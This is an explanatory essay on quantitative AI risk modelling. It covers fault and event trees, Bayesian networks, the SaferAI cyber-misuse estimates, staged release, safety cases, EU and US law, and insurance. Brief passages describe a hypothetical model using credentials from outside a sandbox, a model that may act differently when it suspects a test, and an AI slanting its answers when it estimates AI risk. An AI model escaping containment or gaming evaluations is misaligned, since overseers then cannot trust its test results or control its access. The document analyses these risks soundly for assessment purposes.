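The company's tests show how often the agent tries to delete the wrong records, planted errors show how often a check misses such an attempt, and logs show how often a backup fails. A risk model combines this evidence into one estimate by setting out explicitly how these events are connected and how likely each one is.

Risk models that combine evidence follow the approach of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The analysts broke an accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates.

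### An event tree and a fault tree

An event tree starts with one event and follows what could happen next. Suppose the agent tries to destroy a client's records in one task out of 1,000. The check misses 10% of these attempts, and no usable backup exists for 1% of the records that the agent then deletes. With 1,000,000 tasks a month, the tree has four endings:

| Ending | Probability per task | Expected number a month |
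|---|---|---|
| No dangerous attempt | 0.999 | 999,000 |
| Dangerous attempt, check stops it | 0.001 × 0.9 | 900 |
| Check misses it, staff restore a backup | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 99 |
| Check misses it, no backup exists | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 |

The last row is the severe failure, which has a probability of one in a million per task. Its second and third factors are conditional probabilities, so the 1% applies only to records the agent has just deleted. If badly configured folders both confuse the agent and are left out of the nightly backup, the right figure might be 5%, and the company would lose five clients' records a month.

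A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. For two independent causes, the OR gate gives

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

Suppose a backup is unusable either because the nightly job never ran (0.6% of cases) or because the copy is corrupt (0.4%). The OR gate combines these into a failure probability of just under 1%, the figure in the event tree. The fault tree also shows that ensuring the nightly job runs would prevent about 60% of the losses.

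### Bayesian networks

The event tree uses the same average miss rate for every folder. A Bayesian network can include the reasons the rate varies. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it influences, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes.

Suppose 1% of tasks involve folders with misleading names, and these tasks produce half of the 1,000 dangerous attempts a month. The check misses 19% of the attempts in these folders and 1% of the others, so it misses 95 + 5 = 100 in total, as before. But the company can now also reason from effects to causes, because 95% of the missed attempts involve a misleading name. If the company renamed those folders and the agent then handled them like any others, permanent losses would fall from one a month to about one every 20 months.

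This detail requires more estimates. An event with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities in its table, so an event with ten causes needs 1,024.

### Why multiplying best guesses can mislead

The estimate of one loss a month multiplies three best guesses. Suppose each true value is equally likely to be a third of the best guess, equal to it, or three times as high. If the three errors are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations:

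| Expected losses a month | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 27 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 6 |
| 1/9 | 3 |
| 1/27 | 1 |

The average is 3.0 losses a month, three times the product of the best guesses, because tripling a guess adds more than dividing it by three removes. The average of 1/3, 1 and 3 is 1.44, and 1.44 cubed is about 3. The single worst combination contributes a third of the average.

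Most models have too many combinations of input values to list. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results approximate the distribution of possible outcomes, including its average and extremes.

The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how the inputs vary together. If the three guesses in the example are always all too high or all too low, the average rises from 3.0 to 9.3 losses a month.

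### Scanning for hazards and estimating in bands

All these calculations start from a list of scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for making this list for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through four categories: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible if that item reaches its highest plausible level.

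For each item, assessors consider the harm an agent could do by performing a task well as well as by performing it badly. The office agent might destroy records because it misreads a folder name. It might also correctly follow a client's instruction to erase files that the law requires the client to keep. Assessors then examine pairs of items, such as skill at writing code combined with access to the backup server.

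Assessors next trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They note how the damage could grow, for example when many organisations rely on the same faulty system. They then place each scenario in a likelihood band and in one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the framework suggests estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do.

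Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because exact figures for unprecedented events would suggest false precision. Multiplying these bands can produce a very wide range. If the company knew each of the three probabilities in its event tree only to within a factor of ten, their product could range over a factor of 1,000. When a team's estimates differ, Wisakanto and colleagues favour the highest reasonable one, to avoid underestimating the risk. That makes sense for screening, but a sum of such estimates is not an expected loss.

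The framework is designed for breadth rather than depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Its software was still an early test version when the paper appeared, so its value for finding missed hazards has not yet been shown.

### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, chose the opposite balance, with few scenarios and a number for every step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied its method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The method has six steps:

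1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete a given test task.
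6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

One scenario concerns small criminal groups that attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The best guesses for the baseline are ten groups, 200 attempts per group a year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage each time:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

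Even the first number is calculated from guesses. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates, assumed that a third were groups of the right size, and multiplied by the shares that chose such targets and used such methods. The sources were unclear about one of these shares, and the team settled on 40%. Using 80% would have doubled the estimated loss.

For the risk with AI, most of the estimates came from simulated experts. The team gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas and asked each for a best guess and a range. These are the results for the ransomware scenario if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of autumn 2025:

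| Input or output | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group a year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total loss a year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

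The chance of success has the widest range, followed by the number of groups. For a hypothetical AI that can complete every task in the chosen tests, the most likely loss rises to $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap almost entirely.

The baseline of $102 million and the most likely total of $103 million with AI come from different methods, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the total with AI is the peak of a simulated distribution. Using best guesses for both gives roughly $260 million a year with AI, about two and a half times the baseline. The two methods can also give very different chances of success for an attack. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine uncertain steps of the AI-aided attack gives 11%, or 3.7% if the victim's payment counts as a tenth step.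 The most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%, because a low draw for any one step lowers the whole product.

### What drives the results

The estimated risk was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The main driver among the four factors varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts expected AI tools to cause some friction for these attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

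Murray and colleagues used human experts only for the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, recruiting nine of the 43 they approached. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. Switching between human and simulated experts can therefore change the result more than switching between the autumn 2025 AI and the hypothetical one.

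The link from test scores to crime is another weak point. The two tests are Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither covers social engineering, the manipulation of people. The model also ties the size of a ransom payment to Cybench scores, although the team notes that the two are probably barely related.

The models also leave out any response by defenders and any safeguards on the AI, so their estimates tend to be too high if defenders adopt AI quickly or if the safeguards work. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities.

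### Taking a parameter from an experiment

An experiment can replace one of these judgements with a measurement. In a model of biological misuse, for example, one parameter is how much AI raises a novice's chance of completing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial published in February 2026, tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

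The risk model should use the whole confidence interval for uplift rather than a single value of zero, and only for novices doing similar tasks. In an invented trial with two groups of 76 people, eight people in each group succeed. The ratio of the two success rates is exactly 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.5, so the data would be compatible with AI reducing the success rate by 60% or multiplying it by 2.5.

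Such a range can still show that an estimate is wrong. If experts had estimated a tenfold uplift for the same people and tasks, the invented trial would be strong evidence against their estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends this kind of partial validation, in which researchers compare a trial's result with the model's existing estimate before adding the new data to the model.

The result also becomes outdated quickly, because it applies to the AI models of mid-2025 and developers have since released much more capable ones. Cybench shows the pace in another field, where GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in autumn 2025. A trial with people takes months to plan, run and analyse, so its results usually apply to models that users have already replaced. Partly for this reason, Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to test tasks. When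 a new model completes a harder task, an analyst can use the corresponding estimate without a new trial, but that estimate is also a judgement.

### Checking the predictions against attacks

Backtesting means comparing a model's output with what actually happened. Murray and colleagues made one rough check of their baseline, which implies ransom income of about $210,000 a year for each member of a criminal group. If the roughly 3,000 people they assume work in this trade all earned that much, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement supports the general scale of the income estimate, but it depends on the assumed number of people and does not test whether ten groups fit the scenario.

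The predictions about AI are harder to check. The range for the ransomware scenario is so wide that an actual loss of either $20 million or $1 billion would fit it. Official counts rarely separate attacks by the size of the criminal group and the method used. Victims often keep attacks secret, and participants in the risk-modelling workshop noted that the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. Even a sharp rise in reported attacks during autumn 2026 would support only the direction of the predictions, because changes in reporting and other causes could explain part of the rise.

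Relative predictions are easier to test. Under the models, AI would increase the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly change the number attacking large ones. If that is right, small companies should make up a growing share of ransomware victims. Errors that change both counts by the same proportion, such as those from a general increase in reporting, would not affect that share.

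Even this kind of test is unavailable for catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that nobody can show that a model predicts such events correctly until some have happened, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent them. Analysts can at least vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes. This shows which inputs deserve more research, but a conclusion that stays the same when the inputs vary can still be wrong.

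### A network for setting thresholds

The SaferAI models are technically simple Bayesian networks too, in which each step in an attack depends on the step before it and on a test score. This structure is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not to answer other questions, such as how one step's success changes the odds of another.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of the many connected conditions that determine whether an AI-enabled threat crosses a risk threshold, using phishing as a case study. The network includes both attackers' capabilities and defences, so an analyst can estimate how much a particular defence lowers the probability of crossing the threshold.

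The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so representing attackers and defenders who repeatedly respond to each other requires extra structure, such as a separate copy of each event for each month. The tables also grow quickly, and Jackson and colleagues, like SaferAI, are short of data to fill them in.

### What 22 experts left unresolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares these two approaches and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One unresolved problem is dependence between inputs. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be dependent, so a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume independence, which is doubtful because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

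Estimating all 45 correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes. SaferAI partly accounts for them by drawing all the inputs in each simulation run from the same expert, so an expert who expects high risk throughout produces some very high totals. This captures disagreement between experts, but not all the ways one expert's errors could be related.

The participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A model with more steps can represent an attack more faithfully, but each step requires another estimate, and many of these estimates are based on little evidence. They did not agree on how often to update a model, though most thought that major events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should trigger a review.

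They did largely agree that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models might estimate very different annual losses but rank the same safeguards in the same order, which can be enough to choose between them. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or the same language model. When AI is used to estimate AI risk, a more capable system might also recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers.

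### The scenarios nobody listed

The most basic objection, raised earlier, is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites Heidy Khlaaf's 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for this objection, and later developers of risk models largely concede it. Wisakanto and colleagues call a complete list impossible, and Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. Their method has trouble even with known attacks that a particular group does not yet attempt, because the baseline number of attackers is then zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

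The usual reply is that an incomplete model can still rank safeguards and expose assumptions. The company's event tree shows both the value of this reply and its limits. Suppose the company can afford either a second, independent check that also misses 10% of dangerous attempts, or better backups that fail in 0.2% of cases instead of 1%. The tree covers only deletions. Now suppose the agent also overwrites 50 clients' records with nonsense each month, which neither check can detect:

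| Safeguard | Losses a month, deletions only | Losses a month, with overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Second check | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Better backups | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The original tree favours the second check, but better backups prevent more losses in total. An incomplete model therefore ranks safeguards reliably only if adding the missing scenarios would not change the order. The model still makes the dispute easier to settle, because a critic can point to the missing branch and the company can test how often the agent overwrites files.

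The workshop participants argued that if a model covers only some scenarios, its total is best read as a lower bound on the risk, provided that the estimates for those scenarios are sound. In their view, a lower bound can justify adding a safeguard but cannot establish that a system is safe enough.

Hard limits reduce the need for a complete list. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For the office agent, such a guarantee could be a backup system that the agent cannot change. It would protect the stored copies from deletion, overwriting and any other action by the agent that the tree omits.

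## How risk estimates enter the decision to deploy

Suppose the company's risk model estimates that the office agent will destroy one client's records a month. Better evidence can correct that estimate, but evidence alone can't settle whether one a month is acceptable. That depends on what the agent's work is worth, how much harm a loss does and who bears it, so two managers who agree on the estimate can still disagree about whether to release the agent.

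### Criteria for acceptable risk

Under the simplest criterion, the company releases the agent if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss. Because expected loss gives no extra weight to a loss that would close the company, the company may also set a limit on another measure of risk, for example expected shortfall.

Regulators of dangerous industries often limit the frequency of accidents. An F/N diagram shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit is a line on this diagram that falls as N rises, and its slope reflects how much worse society considers one large accident than many small ones.

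The company could draw such a line for the number of clients affected instead of deaths. Suppose it allows 12/N events a year that destroy the records of at least N clients. This limit allows an event that affects at least 100 clients about once in eight years. A steeper limit of 12/N² allows one only about once in 833 years. The shared fault described earlier, which destroys 100 clients' records in one month out of 1,000, would happen about once in 83 years. That meets the first limit but is ten times as often as the second allows.

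Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit, and a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. The operator must make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A safeguard that costs $150,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected losses fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. Critics call the principle vague because "grossly" has no fixed value.

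Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected limits from other industries:

| Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour | – |
| UK nuclear: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances: 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million |
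| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. An AI developer therefore can't look up the acceptable level of risk.

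Setting a limit also requires deciding which risks count toward it. The US space industry once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase in risk over a baseline without the system. They would measure this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it does, each developer could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

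### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model add no more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a stated amount of damage. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do a specific thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but capability thresholds are easier to check. The amount of computation used in training is easier still to measure, but it is such a poor proxy for risk that Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

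They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. The ransomware model described earlier shows how uncertain this step is. Its most likely yearly loss was $103 million with the best AI of autumn 2025 and $196 million with an AI that completes every test task. If the limit were $150 million, the capability threshold would lie between the capabilities of those two AIs. But if an analyst used the 95th percentile instead of the most likely loss, the loss with the AI of autumn 2025 would already be more than ten times the limit.

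Developers have mostly adopted the part of this recommendation about capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities or by estimates of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' safety frameworks. If a developer doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, its capability thresholds for hacking and biology, for example, may permit very different amounts of harm.

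### A release decision worked through

Suppose the company is 90% sure that its new agent destroys a client's records once in a million tasks. It gives a 10% probability to a much worse rate, one in 10,000. Each failure costs $100,000, including legal costs, and 1,000,000 tasks a month bring a benefit of $0.8 million. The expected monthly loss is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) × $100,000 = $1.09 million.

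The expected loss exceeds the benefit, so full release is not justified, even though the agent is probably good. The small chance that the agent has the bad rate contributes $1 million of that loss.

The company can instead release the agent for 30,000 tasks. A bad agent has only a 5% chance of completing them without a failure, while a good one has a 97% chance. Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

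| Evidence | Belief in the worse rate | Expected monthly loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limited release | 10% | $1.09 million | −$0.29 million |
| 30,000 tasks, no failure | 0.6% | $0.16 million | +$0.64 million |
| 30,000 tasks, one failure | 36% | $3.7 million | −$2.9 million |

The limited release has an expected loss of about $33,000 and a benefit of $24,000, so the company pays about $9,000 for the evidence. The break-even point is a 7% probability of the worse rate, which the company would reach after about 3,800 clean tasks. The remaining 26,000 tasks give it a margin in case its original 10% estimate was too low.

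Among other simplifications, the example allows only two failure rates. A rate between them would be harder to rule out with the trial. At one in 100,000, the agent would lose $1 million a month, more than it earns, yet it would have a 74% chance of passing. If the company also gave that rate a 10% probability, taken from the good rate, a clean trial would lower it only to 8.7%. The expected loss would then be $0.24 million a month, which is still low enough to favour release.

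The fixed cost of $100,000 leaves out the shared archive. The calculation also combines the company's money and the clients' losses as if they belonged to one person, but a client whose records are gone gets none of the $0.8 million unless the company pays compensation.

The largest omission is the option to stop early. The company would lose $10 million only if it let a bad agent run for the whole month. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, the agent would destroy about three clients' records on the first day. If the company noticed the failures and withdrew the agent that evening, it would lose about $0.3 million, and even full release would be worth trying. If clients discover missing records only weeks later, the company can't withdraw the agent quickly, and 30,000 tasks without a reported failure are not yet evidence that the agent is safe. The case for a limited release therefore depends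 heavily on how fast the company can detect a loss.

### Staged release and stopping rules

A staged release expands use in steps as evidence accumulates. In a hypothetical pilot, an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

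If the physician finds no error in the first 100 cases, the zero-failure bound puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 error-free cases, the bound falls to 0.6%. These would be poor figures for a dangerous drug, but here the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the severity of a mistake, and during the first stage the physician can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Both bounds assume that the physician recognises every error and that later patients resemble those already reviewed.

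A stopping rule states in advance which results end a stage. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and a stage covers 500 cases. One error gives an upper bound of about 0.9% and two give about 1.3%, so the stage can have at most one error. Setting this limit beforehand matters because a developer who exceeds it by one error will usually find a reason to exclude that error.

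How fast the stages may grow is a question that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, answer for self-driving vehicles. They call the process confidence bootstrapping. Instead of estimating a failure rate, they ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. The analyst supplies one number, the prior confidence P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If the system has run without an accident, and the planned future operation is k times as long as the past, the chance of no accident in that future is at least the lowest value of

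[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far. A system with a very high failure rate would already have failed, and one with a very low rate would probably survive the next period too, so the worst case is a failure rate in between. When P is 90% and k is 5, x is about 0.7 in the worst case, and the chance of no accident is 94%.

This suits the small program that blocks the office agent's permanent deletions, because engineers could plausibly build it without a fault. Suppose the company starts from 30,000 clean tasks and wants a 95% chance that each new stage passes without a loss:

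| Prior confidence that the blocker has no fault | Next stage, as a multiple of all past tasks | Stages to reach 1,000,000 tasks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 82% | 1 | 6 |
| 92% | 5 | 2 |

The 5% limit applies to each stage separately. Over all the stages, the chance of a loss could reach 18% in the second row, which is the whole probability that the blocker has a fault. A single loss caused by the blocker would prove that a fault exists, so the argument would no longer hold. The company would then have to repair the program and establish its confidence again.

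This confidence covers less time when a fleet is growing, because more vehicles are on the road in the later period. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate and k is 5, a year without accidents supports only about another year and a half. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years, and then the manufacturer adds ten a month. The period for which it has 95% confidence drops to about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15 months. The number of copies of an office agent can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles, since copies don't have to be manufactured, so a limit on tasks is safer than a limit on months.

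### Safety cases

A developer needs to combine test results, engineering evidence and stopping rules into one justification. A safety case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The top claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", is too vague to test, so the analyst splits it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

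For the office agent, the top claim might be that it destroys at most one client's records per million tasks. One branch of the argument would rest on 3,000,000 test tasks without a loss. It would also depend on other claims, for instance that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the checker notices every loss. Numbers support some of these claims, and others rest on design documents or judgement.

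Bloomfield and colleagues add defeaters, or reasons for doubt, to the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a client's missing records. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the testers left out password-protected archives, the agent may still handle them well, but the test doesn't provide evidence that it does.

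Attaching a confidence to the whole argument is difficult. Suppose a Bayesian analysis of the test gives a 95% probability that the loss rate is below one in a million, provided that the test was sound. The company is 90% sure that the tasks were representative and 95% sure that the checker works. If these doubts are independent, the probability that everything holds is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 81%.

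The second and third figures are judgements, and the product leaves out any doubts that nobody listed. The 81% figure also doesn't measure what happens in the other 19% of cases. If the agent's true rate in those cases is one in 10,000, the company should expect about 20 losses a month instead of one, nearly all of them due to the possibility that the argument is wrong. A second line of evidence with different weaknesses would help more than another million clean test tasks, which would hardly help because they would share the same weaknesses.

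Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. They write that in many cases analysts will answer defeaters until none seems significant and then describe their confidence as "adequate". In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how badly a thorough assessment can go wrong.

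### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on estimating risk. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

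That chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to several steps:

- They estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.
- They define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, to which they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached.
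- They apply a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.
- They proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
- They report their reasons to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

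The Code lists gradual expansion of access as one possible safeguard. It sets no maximum probability for any harm. It accepts estimates in words as well as in percentages and euros, so one signatory could comply with a probability distribution and another with the single word "moderate". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirement for risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* is more critical, because the Code requires "state of the art" methods and the workshop paper finds no consensus on what those are.

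California relies on disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the law aims to make developers more transparent about how they define and assess their risk thresholds.

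California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It sets no numerical threshold for probability, so each developer decides what probability is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

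New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and it sets no maximum probability of harm.

### From a measured rate to the word "low"

Developers use a lot of judgement when they turn a measured rate into a verbal risk rating. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a new model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for its predecessor, and the developer rates the risk of serious unsafe behaviour as low.

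The fall from 40% to 3% is strong evidence of better behaviour in that test, but it does not by itself show that the risk is low. To estimate a rate of harm from the 3%, an analyst needs to know how often such an opening arises in real work and how often using it does damage. Suppose one task in 100,000 contains an opening, and one intrusion in 100 causes serious harm. A billion tasks would then produce about three serious cases, or about 300 if one task in 1,000 contains an opening.

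If the new model also treats inputs as possible tests more often than its predecessor did, the 3% may understate its rate in real use by an unknown factor. A verbal rating, unlike a bare percentage, can reflect such doubts, but outsiders can't tell how much the doubts affected it or what result would have changed "low" to "moderate". A developer could fix this by publishing, before the tests, which results would lead to each rating.

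### Insurance

An insurer has to turn an estimate into a price. For the office agent, the expected loss was $1.09 million a month before the limited release and $0.16 million after it. An insurer that shared the company's beliefs would charge those amounts plus a margin for costs and uncertainty. The clean trial would therefore save the company over $0.9 million a month in premiums, giving it a financial reason to collect evidence that others accept. LawAI argues that insurers act as private regulators in this way. They reduce their own losses by encouraging cheap safeguards and monitoring customers, as car insurers do with safety training and devices that record driving.

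Private insurance works less well for catastrophes, which have no claims history and could bankrupt the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly. Developers who use more than a certain amount of computation in training would have to participate, and riskier developers would pay more. Trout concedes that the financial argument for government insurance fails for existential risks, because no government could pay for those either.

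AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose their value if a defined disaster happens. The bonds' prices would give some indication of how likely the disaster is. If investors accept an extra 2% return on a one-year bond that the disaster would wipe out, they probably think the chance of it happening that year is at most about 2%.

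In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters. They based the proposal on an annual exercise under the federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashed into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

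Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, so a scenario confined to one place would miss most of the damage. But they argue that many of the losses would resemble those insurers already estimate, and they point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters.

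That last claim is too strong. The exercise estimates what a scenario would cost if it happened, so it provides the damage in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet but not the probability. An insurer can carefully estimate the cost of a disaster that will almost certainly never occur. The cost estimates would still be useful for planning, and a regulator could combine them with probabilities from elsewhere.

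### Should regulators set numerical limits?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for numerical limits on risk. A developer that has to name its limit before the assessment can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. The same limit can apply to hacking and to biological weapons, so safety spending goes where it prevents the most harm. A limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards, while a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date. Without a public limit, companies still accept some level of risk on everyone's behalf, usually without stating it.

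The main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the largest risks reliably. A strict limit would then reward whoever produces the lowest estimate. A range as wide as the ransomware model's lets a developer choose favourable assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, but a regulator needs expertise and data to check an estimate. It is also politically difficult to agree on how many deaths a technology's benefits justify.

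Evidence from aviation supports both sides. Its one-in-a-billion limit has guided design for decades, but Bishop and colleagues point out that Western regulators accept evidence of careful development instead of asking manufacturers to show statistically that software meets the limit. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both careful production and independent checks that include statistical testing, but usually for systems whose required failure rates are high enough to test.

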